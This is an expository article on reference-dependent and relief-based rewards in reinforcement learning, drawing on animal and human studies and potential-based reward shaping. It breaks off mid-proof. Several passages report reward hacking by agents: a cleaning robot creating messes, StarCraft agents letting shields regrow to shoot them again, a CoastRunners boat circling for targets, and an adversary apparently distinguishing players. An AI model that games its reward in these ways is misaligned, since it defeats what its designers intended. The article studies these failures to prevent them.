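# Reference-dependent rewards and penalty removal in reinforcement learning agents

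## Reference points, contrast and relief in a reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Usually the reward depends on how good the resulting situation is. A reference-dependent reward depends instead on how the situation compares with a reference point: the system's recent scores, its own forecast, its previous attempt at the task, or a penalty that has just ended. Designers mostly choose such rewards because they can make learning faster or steadier. However, the system can then earn more by making the reference point worse, without improving the outcome.

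*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early statement of the problem, using a cleaning robot as its example. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, and if it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The second robot has this incentive because it is rewarded only for removing a mess, so there must first be a mess to remove.

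### An agent, an alarm and a switch

A room with an alarm and a switch is enough to illustrate the field's basic terms. The alarm has two *states*, quiet and sounding. At each step the *agent* (the learning system) observes the state, receives a *reward*, and takes one of two *actions*. It either presses the switch, which changes the state, or leaves the switch alone. The reward is −1 when the alarm is sounding and 0 when it is quiet. This is a *level reward* because it depends only on how good the current state is and involves no comparison. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

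The agent learns to maximise its *return*, the sum of its future rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further *discount factor* γ. Here γ = 0.9, so a penalty costs 1 point now, 0.9 on the next step and 0.81 on the step after that. One way to read the number, which the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* offers, is as a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves the game at any step. An alarm that sounds forever therefore costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The *value* V of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it under a given policy, and three policies are enough to show the range:

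| Policy | Value when quiet | Value when sounding |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | −10 |
| Press only when the alarm sounds | 0 | −1 |
| Press at every step | −4.74 | −5.26 |

An agent that presses at every step hears the alarm on alternate steps. If the alarm is sounding at the start, the discounted penalties add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. Starting from quiet delays the series by one step, which multiplies the total by 0.9. The best policy is to press only when the alarm sounds, and it needs no separate reward for switching the alarm off, because the plain penalty already makes the press worth 9 points.

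An agent does not begin with the true values. It keeps a *value estimate*, V̂, and corrects it with the *prediction error*:

δ = reward + γ × V̂(next state) − V̂(present state)

Suppose the switch has been broken for so long that the agent's estimates have settled at V̂(sounding) = −10 and V̂(quiet) = 0. Someone repairs the switch and the agent presses it. The prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = +9. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split this quantity into "payout", the surprise in the reward itself, and "good news", the change in what the agent can expect later. Here the payout is zero because the agent forecast the penalty of 1 correctly, so all 9 points are good news. The learning algorithm then raises V̂(sounding). Once the estimate reaches its correct value of −1, the same press gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Daswani and Leike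 prove more generally that the prediction error averages zero for an agent that knows its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning this error only drives the learning, though a designer can also use it as the agent's reward.

An agent may take a long time to learn that ending a bad condition helps it avoid a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* includes a game in which a monster can damage the agent. The damage lasts until the agent visits a repair station, and if a monster attacks again before then, the agent loses 10 points. The repair itself earns nothing, so visiting the station seems useless until the agent learns that being damaged is bad, which it has to discover by chance while collecting prizes elsewhere. To speed up this learning, a designer might add a bonus for the repair, based on a comparison of the agent's condition before and after the visit.

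### What the outcome can be compared with

A general form covers the bonus and its relatives:

r′ = f(outcome − reference)

The *reference point* is the level against which the outcome counts as good or bad, and f turns the gap between the two into a reward. In the simplest case, the reward is the gap itself. The interesting differences between designs are mostly in where the reference point comes from.

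The reference point can be a fixed level. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents whose reward combined three terms: the task's own reward r, the gap between r and an aspiration level ρ set by the designer, and the gap between r and the agent's own estimate of its action's value. With ρ = −0.5, the alarm agent would receive +0.5 on quiet steps and −0.5 on noisy ones. The two states still differ by one point, and in a task that never ends, every policy's return rises by the same 5 points, so the best policy doesn't change. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, point out that such a shift does change the problem when the task is divided into episodes. The agent may then gain by making an episode longer or shorter.

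Past rewards can also supply the reference. The method in *Reward Centering* (2024) subtracts the running average of observed rewards from each new reward. Wan and colleagues found that a variant of the method improved learning in a wide range of continuing tasks and did not worsen it in the rest. With this method, the alarm agent's reward for a quiet step is +0.5 if the alarm sounded on half of the steps in the average, and close to zero after a long silence.

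The third component in Dubey and colleagues' simulations uses a prediction as the reference point. Gershman (2025) also does this in *Subjective functions*, which proposes an agent that chooses its own goals according to the prediction errors they are expected to produce.

An earlier attempt at the same task could also serve as the reference point. In *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026), a language model learns to edit another policy's context. Its reward is R(c₁) − R(c₀), the performance after the edit minus performance before it.

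Finally, the reference can be a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, describes a training method called PAIRED, in which one program designs practice levels for a learner. Ideally, the designer's reward would be the learner's regret, the amount by which the learner falls short of the best possible play. Since nobody knows the best possible play, a second player stands in for it, and the designer earns the second player's score minus the learner's.

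### Three events that go by the name of penalty removal

"Removing a penalty" is an ambiguous phrase, and the ambiguity matters because the agent has a different amount of control in each case.

In the most direct case, the agent's own action ends a penalised condition. The alarm sounds, the agent presses the switch, and the level reward rises from −1 to 0. Any extra reward for this change therefore reinforces pressing the switch.

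An expected penalty may also fail to come. Suppose the room has a warning lamp that has always lit up one step before the alarm. For an agent that switches the alarm off at once, the lamp's value estimate is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. If the lamp then lights up but the alarm stays quiet, every reward in the sequence is 0, but the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−0.9) = +0.9. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) treats relief in much this way, as a correction to anticipated distress. A reward built on the agent's predictions rewards the agent when an expected penalty doesn't arrive, whereas a level reward gives it nothing.

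The designer could instead drop the penalty from the reward, so that the alarm still sounds but without lowering the reward. If the agent's estimate for the sounding alarm was −1, its next press brings a prediction error of +1, which looks like relief. The error fades as the estimate rises to 0. After that, the agent has no reason to press the switch and keep the room quiet, even if the designer meant the change as a kindness or a prize for good work.

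Below, *penalty removal* means the end of a penalised condition, or the absence of an expected penalty, when this acts as a reward. *Dropping a penalty* means a change that the designer makes to the reward itself.

### Contrast-seeking, relief-seeking and ordinary escape

Words like "relief" suggest feelings. Daswani and Leike call the prediction error "happiness" but explicitly set aside whether any agent consciously experiences it. The two behaviours discussed here can also be studied without settling that question, because both can be observed in the level reward.

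An agent is *contrast-seeking* if it gives up level reward in order to widen the gap between an outcome and its reference point. It is *relief-seeking* if it brings about or prolongs a penalised condition in order to receive a reward when the condition ends. In both definitions, "in order to" means that the behaviour depends on the reward for the gap or the ending, and would disappear in training if the designer removed that reward. People can also be contrast-seeking. Gershman cites evidence that people prefer a rising series of payments even when it gives them a lower total income, and one can establish this from their choices without asking how the money made them feel.

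In the table of policies, an agent in a quiet room that presses at every step, switching the alarm on and then off again, has a level return of −4.74 where it could have had 0. Prolonging the alarm loses less and is probably harder to notice. If someone else sets off the alarm and the agent lets it run for three extra steps before pressing, its level return is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.44, which is 2.44 less than the −1 it would get by pressing at once.

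Switching off an alarm is not suspicious in itself. When somebody else has set it off, the designer wants the agent to end it quickly, and doing so raises the agent's return for the level from −10 to −1. The press that ends an alarm looks the same in a relief-seeking agent and a well-behaved one, and any bonus for it is the same size. The agents differ in who started the alarm and how long they let it sound. A count of successful switch-offs would give the agent that makes its own alarms the higher score.

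### Three questions to ask of a design

The *loop test* adds up the discounted reward along a path that returns to its starting state and compares the total with that of waiting in the starting state for the same number of steps. Suppose the designer keeps the penalty and adds a bonus of 2 for switching the alarm off. Starting from quiet, the agent presses and receives 0. On the next step it hears the alarm, presses again and receives −1 + 2 = 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9. Two quiet steps would have brought 0, so the loop earns more reward than waiting, and the agent can repeat it forever. With a bonus of 0.5, the loop's total is −0.45, which is worse than waiting.

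Loops of this kind turn up in practice. In a StarCraft II benchmark that Dharna and colleagues describe, a team of agents earned reward for damage to enemy units, measured in hit points or shield points. One of the game's races has shields that grow back, and the agents learned to hold off destroying its units, let the shields recover and shoot them down again. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. CoastRunners has no reference point, but reward accumulates with each loop in the same way. Dharna and colleagues conclude that one has to examine the environment along with the reward, since the agent would have had no reason to circle if the targets had stayed down. This also applies to reference-dependent rewards.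 With some rewards, an agent gains nothing by looping in any environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that a bounded reward gives every endless path from the same start the same total exactly when it equals the discounted change in a *potential*, a bounded number attached to each state.

An agent that can lower its reference point can gain reward without improving the outcome. The alarm agent cannot change an aspiration level fixed by the designer, but it can lower a running average of its own rewards by sounding the alarm. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, the score before an edit is known before the model acts, so subtracting it does not affect which single edit is best. This is less clear over several rounds, because one round's result can become the next round's starting point. PAIRED shows what can happen when an agent can influence the reference. The researchers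 tested it on a simulated robot, with an adversary that could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. The adversary's reward was the gap between the stand-in player's score and the learner's. It appeared to tell the two apart, applying stronger forces to the learner and making things easier for the stand-in, though the researchers did not fully establish how it recognised them. Where the reference is the agent's own prediction, the worry is self-deception, and Gershman lists resistance to it among the properties that a good objective should have.

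The function f can treat gains and losses relative to the reference point differently. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts a model of human choice under risk that uses one function for outcomes above the reference point and another for outcomes below it. A simpler asymmetry is enough to change what the alarm agent learns. Suppose the reward on each step is the change in level reward that the agent's action produces, with drops multiplied by a weight λ. Switching the alarm on gives −λ and switching it off one step later gives 0.9, so the total is 0.9 − λ. With equal weights (λ = 1), the agent loses 0.1 each time. At λ = 0.5 it gains 0.4, and at λ = 0 it gains the full 0.9. Presumably, the StarCraft agents' cycle also produced a net gain only because they lost less reward when a shield regrew than they gained by shooting it down.

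Weighting losses more heavily removes the incentive to repeat the loop, but it can also deter the agent from a worthwhile move. Suppose the agent can reach a better room, worth +1 on every step, only by going through one step of alarm. With equal weights, the trip yields −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8, so the agent goes. With losses weighted double (λ = 2), it yields −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so the agent stays and forgoes a level return of 7.2.

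## How relief and relative reward act on animals and people

Animals and people also learn from rewards that depend on a comparison. There is good evidence in several species that the end of something bad acts as a reward. Learners come to like whatever accompanies the ending and repeat whatever brought it about. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that animals and people are relief-seeking, partly because most of the relevant experiments never let their subjects cause the harm themselves.

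### A cue that follows a shock

*Event Timing in Associative Learning* describes how fruit flies learn to avoid an odour that comes before an electric shock but approach one that comes after it. In *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila*, flies received twelve shocks over a minute and, after a 45-second gap, a minute of odour. After six such rounds, they approached the odour when tested immediately, but not a day later. Gaps of 90 or 135 seconds made the effect significantly weaker. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* reports that the order of events has the same effect when flies learn about colours. Diegelmann, Preuschoff and colleagues (2013) found in *Memory decay and susceptibility to amnesia dissociate punishment- from relief-learning* that the memory of punishment lost half its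 strength over the first 75 minutes, while the memory of relief stayed stable.

People can also say what they think of the cue, and their answers can conflict with their reflexes. In *A rift between implicit and explicit conditioned valence in human pain relief*, Andreatta, Mühlberger and colleagues (2010) showed yellow shapes to 101 volunteers and gave them brief, moderately painful shocks to the forearm. For 33 volunteers, one shape always appeared 6 seconds after the shock. For another 34, the shock came just as the shape vanished, and for the other 34 it came 6 seconds after the shape had gone. Everyone also saw a shape that was never paired with a shock. After 16 pairings the shocks stopped, and the researchers played bursts of loud noise while a shape was on the screen. They measured how hard people blinked, because people startle more strongly when they are afraid and less strongly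 when they see something pleasant.

People blinked less than average when they saw a shape that had followed the shock (p = 0.044), and less than they did for the shape without shocks (p = 0.010). Yet they rated the shape that had followed the shock as more unpleasant after the training than before. The blinking result is statistically modest, but it is hard to explain by an expectation of safety alone, because both shapes came before at least 20 seconds without shocks and so were about equally good signs that no shock was near.

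Andreatta and colleagues suggest that an automatic process registers the relief while conscious judgement takes in the whole unpleasant episode. In the loop test's terms, the rating resembles the total for the loop, including the shock, and the blink resembles the reward for the last step. A person can apparently hold both valuations at once. A reinforcement learning agent has a single reward, so if a designer rewards only the last step, nothing in the agent corresponds to the bad rating.

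### Opponent-process theory

Andreatta and colleagues explain their result with a theory that the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit published in 1974. It has four steps:

1. A painful event sets off an unpleasant reaction, which starts at once and lasts as long as the event does.
2. The unpleasant reaction sets off an opposing, pleasant one. This builds up slowly and cancels part of the unpleasantness, so that the person feels only the difference.
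3. When the event ends, the unpleasant reaction stops immediately but the pleasant one takes time to fade. For a while the person feels only the pleasant reaction, and a shape that appears at this moment becomes associated with it.
4. If the event happens again and again, the pleasant reaction becomes stronger and lasts longer, while the unpleasant one stays much the same. The event then feels less bad and its ending feels better.

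The last step matters most for relief-seeking, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose a shock lasts three steps and the unpleasant reaction is worth −10 on each. The opposing reaction grows by 2 on every step of the shock and shrinks by 1 on every step afterwards. With practice, its growth rises from 2 to 3. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the alarm example, the totals are:

| Growth of the opposing reaction | Felt during the shock | Felt afterwards | Discounted total |
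|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step | −8, −6, −4 | +5, falling by 1 per step to 0 | −7.1 |
| 3 per step | −7, −4, −1 | +8, falling by 1 per step to 0 | +9.5 |

The whole episode is at first worse than no shock, but after repeated shocks it becomes better, and a learner that maximised this total would then seek out the shock. The theory therefore allows relief-seeking, but it doesn't specify the sizes of the two reactions, and with slightly different numbers the total stays negative however often the shock is repeated. Andreatta and colleagues also note that their experiment cannot directly verify that the two processes exist.

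### Relief when an expected pain does not come

Leknes, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Relief as a Reward*, studied relief from pain that people expected but didn't get, whereas in the shock experiments the bad event happened. Eighteen volunteers in a brain scanner saw warnings that lasted 6 seconds. After half of the warnings they felt intense heat on the arm (49 °C on average), and after the rest they saw a message that no heat was coming. In separate trials, they imagined either neutral scenes or pleasant ones, such as a warm bath or a favourite meal.

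People who dreaded the heat more, and people who were more pessimistic in general, found relief more pleasant, but neither dread nor pessimism was related to how much people enjoyed the imagined scenes. This makes it less likely that some participants gave high ratings to everything. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to unexpected rewards, also varied with the pleasantness of relief but not with that of the imagined scenes. However, eighteen people is a small sample for comparing personalities, and the study did not manipulate how much participants dreaded the heat.

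One would expect this finding if the reference point for relief is a prediction. If the alarm in the room with the warning lamp followed the lamp only half of the time, an agent that knew this would have a value estimate of −0.45 when the lamp lit up, so silence would produce a prediction error of +0.45. An agent that wrongly expected the alarm every time would get +0.9 from the same silence, which is more relief even though the agent is no better off. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a 2025 review, proposes the pleasantness of relief as a proxy for the prediction error that dopamine carries.

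### Learning to switch off pain

*The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* (Zhang, Mano and colleagues, 2018) describes the human experiment that most resembles the alarm and its switch. Nineteen people were kept in constant pain by a device on one arm, heated to about 44 °C. They saw one of two pictures and pressed a left or right button, and sometimes the device then cooled by 13 °C for 4 seconds. For one picture, the better button brought relief 80 percent of the time and the other button 20 percent. For the other picture, the chances were 60 and 40 percent.

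Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how people chose buttons. A standard reinforcement learning model did best, beating a simple rule of repeating whatever had just worked. The model corrects each estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error. On average this fraction was about 0.4. If relief counts as 1 and the estimate for a button starts at 0, one success raises it to 0.4 and a second to 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. The brain scans showed signals matching the model's prediction errors in the putamen, a region involved in learning actions.

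So people learn to end pain much as they learn to obtain other rewards. But the result can be explained without a special reward for the ending, because a plain penalty for each moment of pain would teach the same button presses, as with the alarm. The experiments with flies and blinking volunteers are better evidence for a separate effect of relief, because the odour or shape appeared after the shock was over and had no influence on it.

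Having control may also change how relief feels. Desch, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief*, had 28 people play a wheel of fortune while painful heat warmed their forearm. Players bet on a colour, and the temperature dropped if they won and rose if they lost. In other rounds they received the same temperatures without betting. The heat felt about 7 points milder, on a scale from 0 to 200, after a drop they had won than after an identical drop without a bet. It felt about 12 points worse after a lost bet than after the same increase without one. Zhang and colleagues found no difference in rated relief between sessions with and without control, but their experiment had 19 people and could have missed an effect as small as the one in the wheel game.

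Desch and colleagues repeated the game with two drugs. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, increased the extra relief from winning to about 13 points. With naltrexone, which blocks the brain's own opioids, it was 10 points, not significantly different from the placebo. One colour won 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. On the placebo, players chose the better colour in 64 percent of the later rounds, but on either drug they did no better than chance. Levodopa made relief feel stronger without making people better at getting it. If this holds up, one can't tell from how good relief feels how well people learn from it.

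In rats, too, the reward of relief is separable from the pain itself. Rats in pain come to prefer a place where a treatment has relieved them. According to the 2026 review *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, this preference disappears if researchers block opioid signals in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. The treatment still reduces the rats' sensitivity to touch, so the block seems to remove the reward of relief but not the treatment's physical effect.

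Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that learning about relief differs from learning about rewards. In one, *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) trained 11 rats to press levers for food, for time with another rat, and to avoid or end a mild shock. The rats learned all three tasks. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose when a lever for food or company appeared, but fell when the lever for ending the shock appeared, at the warning tone, and at the start of the shock. Earlier studies of shock avoidance had reported rises in dopamine, so the matter is not settled.

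In *Shared and distinct neural pathways of aversive and appetitive pain-related learning*, Li, Busch and colleagues (2026) taught 68 people that one shape usually came before a rise in pain and another before a fall. People learned both, but they adjusted their opinion of the first shape sooner. After a phase in which neither shape predicted anything, the shape that had signalled relief was back to neutral, but people still rated the one that had signalled worse pain about 13.5 points more unpleasant than at the start, on a 100-point scale. These differences come from exploratory analyses; the main comparison, which measured both shapes against a third with no change in pain, found similar rates of learning. If people do give more weight to things getting worse, they have less reason to repeat a cycle of harm and relief.

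### Rewards that follow hunger, effort or a worse alternative

A good outcome can also gain value by comparison with a less good one. In successive contrast, an animal used to a large reward responds less eagerly to a small one than an animal that has only known the small one, or an animal used to a small reward responds more eagerly to a large one than an animal that has only known the large one. Leo Crespi described the effect in 1942 in rats that ran for food. Experimenters can also look for it within a single animal. In *Dissociating the effects of alternative early-life feeding schedules*, starlings worked for three mealworms at a time, then for one, and then, after getting used to one, for three again. Each bird received one mealworm both just after the drop from three and once it was used to one, so the size of the reward can't explain any difference in how it responded.

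If the reference point is the animal's condition just before the reward, food should gain value when it follows hard work. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a preference in pigeons for the signal for food that they worked harder to get, although the food is the same, and calls it justification of effort. Marco Vasconcelos, Peter Urcuioli and Karen Lionello-DeNolf reported in 2007 that they could not reproduce the result, and Joana Arantes and Randolph Grace reported another failure the following year. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* suggests a different explanation for some such preferences. Pigeons in this experiment did not prefer a key that required more pecks until they had experienced more work leading to more food. Birds with that history may treat effort as a sign of a large reward, which would explain the preference without any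 contrast between the food and the work before it.

The evidence from starlings is stronger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings flew either 4 or 16 one-metre trips for the same food and later preferred the signal that had followed 16 trips. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) review this and related work from their own laboratory in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*. Starlings also preferred a signal they had learned about while hungry to one they had learned about after eating, regardless of how hungry they were when choosing. Pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave consistent results. But starlings showed no preference between signals that differed only in an earlier delay.

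Hunger and effort change how much food is worth to a bird when it learns. Another experiment kept the bird's condition the same and changed only the other food on offer. Starlings learned signals for food that came after 5 seconds (A) or 10 seconds (B) in one setting, and after 10 seconds (C) or 20 seconds (D) in another. They never chose between signals during training. When later given a choice, they preferred C to B, although both meant a 10-second wait, presumably because C had been the better option in its setting. They still preferred A to C, so the actual delay also mattered. When C took 14 seconds and D took 28, the two influences cancelled out and the birds were indifferent between B and C.

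These results do not show that the birds sought contrast. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that the birds chose a signal that had once followed hard work, when choosing it required no extra work. They did not choose to work harder, to become hungry, or to spend time in the setting with the longer delays. The comparison distorted what they learned about each option, and an animal can keep such a distortion all its life without ever acting to increase it.

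### Picking the worse option in a new context

People make a similar mistake with money and points. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023), 561 people in 11 countries learned by trial and error which symbol in each pair was better. In one pair, the better symbol had a 75 percent chance of giving 10 points and the worse one had a 25 percent chance. Another pair had the same probabilities but gave only 1 point. People chose the better symbol about 80 percent of the time in both pairs.

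Then the researchers mixed the pairs. One new choice was between the worse symbol of the rich pair, worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol of the poor pair, worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 points. People chose the symbol worth 2.5 points only 33 percent of the time, and in every country they did worse than chance. When the same options appeared as lotteries with the odds and prizes written out, about 60 percent of choices were correct. So the mistake came from what people had learned by experience, not from a dislike of risk.

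An earlier experiment is closer to relief because it included losses. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about pairs of symbols that could win or lose €1 or €0.10. Afterwards, they more often chose a symbol that lost 10 cents 25% of the time over one that won 10 cents 25% of the time, even though the first loses 2.5 cents on average and the second gains 2.5 cents. Getting nothing had been the good outcome among losses, so people learned to value the symbol that usually delivered nothing, and they still valued it when the alternative was a symbol that won money.

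Bavard and colleagues explain the choices with a reward that is partly relative:

R = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward

The relative reward is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse one, whatever the sums of money, so avoiding a loss of €1 and winning 10 cents both count as 1. The weight ω runs from 0 (only the money counts) to 1 (only the comparison counts). A symbol that wins €0.10 three quarters of the time is worth 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), and one that wins €1 a quarter of the time is worth 0.25 at any ω. The first symbol earns less on average but is preferred once ω exceeds 0.26. The symbol that loses money on average is preferred to the one that gains once ω exceeds just 0.09. A model with this kind of mixture fitted people's behaviour better than models with purely relative or purely absolute rewards.

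It is less certain that relative reward is the right explanation. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* found that, of two equally good options, people prefer the one that was paired with a poorer option during training. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that people picked this option more often during training, because it was easier to recognise as the better of its pair, and then kept picking it. In their own version of the standard task, 73 percent of people first chose the option that had been paired with the poorer one. In another version, where 49 people saw the pair with the stronger alternative 50 times and the other pair 30 times, only 29 percent did. A habit of repeating choices predicts this reversal, whereas a comparison of rewards does not. Across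 15 datasets, a model that combined ordinary rewards with such a habit fitted better than every alternative tested.

The habit could also account for the mistake in the 11 countries. During training, people chose the symbol worth 0.75 points on about 80 percent of its appearances, and the one worth 2.5 points on about 20 percent. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* offers another account, in which people give themselves an internal reward for picking the best option available. A 2026 model in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* still includes relative reward. The dispute matters for research on artificial agents because a learner can appear to respond to contrast between rewards even when its reward contains no comparison.

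### Causing harm for the sake of relief

None of these experiments let people choose their context, so none could show somebody accepting a worse one to enjoy the contrast. Evidence of harm that people bring on themselves comes from clinical work. *Beyond distress relief* (2026) argues that relief at the end of pain reinforces self-injury in some people who get little pleasure from ordinary rewards. These patients report calm and even euphoria afterwards, as well as less distress. If the end of the pain itself produces these feelings, the self-injury is relief-seeking in the full sense.

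Many of these people, however, were already in distress. If self-injury eases that distress, it is a harmful form of escape from an existing condition, and the person hasn't created the condition in order to end it. Reports of how people felt afterwards can't show which explanation is right. The laboratory findings on relief make the argument plausible, but they come from people who received pain from an experimenter and could not ask for more.

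Relief can also prolong a problem without anyone intending it. *Conceptualizing and treating the polytrauma clinical triad* (2026) notes that repeated use of pain treatment can make pain worse, as the opioid epidemic showed. A plain penalty for pain is enough to explain the repeated use, without a special reward for relief, if the person cares mostly about the next few hours and each dose reduces pain now but increases it later.

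Some evidence from flies goes against the stronger claim. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, hungry flies learned that an odour meant sugar. The researchers then presented the odour with 1.5-second, 90-volt shocks every 5 seconds. The longer the test went on, the more the flies avoided the odour. Relief after each shock, plus a reason to expect sugar, wasn't enough to keep them there. However, the experiment tested whether flies would put up with shocks for sugar, and relief from a strong shock could be rewarding without outweighing the shock.

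A direct test would let an animal choose between preventing a shock and ending it. Chow and colleagues used a procedure that comes close. Their rats heard a warning tone, and for the last 10 seconds before the shock they could press a lever to prevent it. If they waited, they could still press the lever to stop the shock once it began. A rat might wait to get relief, or because it was slow or frightened. Researchers could distinguish these cases by blocking opioid signals in the anterior cingulate cortex, which removes the rewarding effect of relief in rats. A rat that had been waiting for relief should then start to press before the shock.

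## Rewarding the end of a penalty

Researchers have to run an experiment to learn whether a rat would bring on a shock for the sake of relief, but the designer of an artificial agent writes the reward and can calculate in advance whether the agent would gain overall by causing the penalised condition. The answer depends on small details of the reward rule. The four rules below all reward the agent for switching off the alarm. Under one of them the agent gains by starting alarms forever, under another it does so if the bonus is large enough, and under the remaining two it never does.

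### Four rules for the same switch

Each state of the alarm room has a number called its *potential*, Φ, which is 0 when the alarm is quiet and −1 when it is sounding. The state before an action is s, and the state after it is s′. The discount factor is still 0.9. The table omits the ordinary penalty of 1 per noisy step to show the effect of each rule on its own.

| Rule | Switching on | Leaving the alarm on, per step | Switching off | One loop from quiet |
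|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus alone | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Charge of 1, bonus of 2 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Discounted difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.9 | +0.1 | +1 | 0 |

The last column shows the result of the loop test for switching the alarm on and then off one step later. Waiting in a quiet room gives a reward of 0 under all four rules, so the agent gains from the loop whenever the loop's total is above 0.

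With the bonus alone, an agent that repeats the loop forever earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.81² + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7, and no other policy earns as much. Restoring the ordinary penalty only reduces this to 0, because the agent loses 1 for the noisy step and gains 1 for ending it. The agent then has no reason to prefer a quiet room to an alarm that sounds every other step.

Suppose instead that the designer gives a penalty of c when the alarm starts and a bonus of B when it ends. The loop's total is −c + γB, so the agent gains from the loop once γB exceeds c. For a penalty of 1, that means any bonus above 1.11. If the penalty applies to the noisy step itself, as the ordinary penalty does, it is discounted as much as the bonus, and any bonus above 1 is enough. Penalising long alarms more heavily doesn't help, since an agent that makes its own alarms can keep them to one step.

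A bonus that grows with the size of the problem gives the agent a reason to prolong an alarm, whereas with a fixed bonus, waiting only delays the reward. Suppose the agent faces an alarm that it can't restart, and the designer gives it 2 points when it stops the alarm for every step the alarm has sounded, on top of the ordinary penalty. Pressing at once earns −1 + 2 = 1. Pressing on the fifth step earns 10 × 0.9⁴ − (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 2.5, which is the highest possible total. The agent would therefore let somebody else's alarm run for five steps. Scaling the reward for repairs to the severity of the damage could have the same effect.

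The plain difference also pays +1 for switching off, but it behaves like a level reward. To see why, add it up along an endless path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Every state after s₀ enters the sum twice: with a plus sign and weight γᵗ when the agent arrives, and with a minus sign and weight γᵗ⁺¹ when the next step is counted. What remains is a fraction 1 − γ of each potential:

total = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀)

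The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because s₀ is its starting state. The remaining terms add up to a level reward of −0.1 for each noisy step. If the designer uses this rule together with the ordinary penalty, the total penalty for noise rises by about 11 percent (slightly more than 10, because the difference arrives one step earlier), and the agent's preferences do not change.

The discounted difference makes the cancellation exact. Arriving in a state now contributes γᵗ × γΦ, and the next step takes away γᵗ⁺¹Φ. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

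total = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With a bounded potential and γ below 1, the first part vanishes as T grows, so an agent earns −Φ(s₀) on every endless path from the same start. This is 0 from a quiet room and 1 from a sounding alarm. Because an agent earns a positive reward even by waiting while the alarm sounds, the loop test compares a loop with waiting in the same state rather than with zero. An agent that switches the alarm off and then on again earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and an agent that leaves it sounding for two steps earns the same amount, 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19.

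If the designer adds the discounted difference to the ordinary penalty, the value of every policy when the alarm is sounding at the start rises by 1, so the gaps between the policies stay the same. Never pressing is now worth −9, pressing only when the alarm sounds is worth 0, and pressing at every step is worth −4.26.

### The theorem behind the discounted difference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this result has nothing to do with alarms. Take any decision problem with a finite set of states, a reward R and a discount factor γ, and add an extra reward F that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full:

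- If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.
- If no such Φ exists, one can find transition probabilities and a reward R for which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it.

The method is called *potential-based reward shaping*. It needs no further conditions when γ is below 1. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, that without discounting, the problem must have an end state that the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward. Every policy must reach that state with certainty. Setting the end state's potential to 0 then keeps the value formulas simple.

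The proof of the first half takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. By definition,

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ × best Q(s′, a′)]

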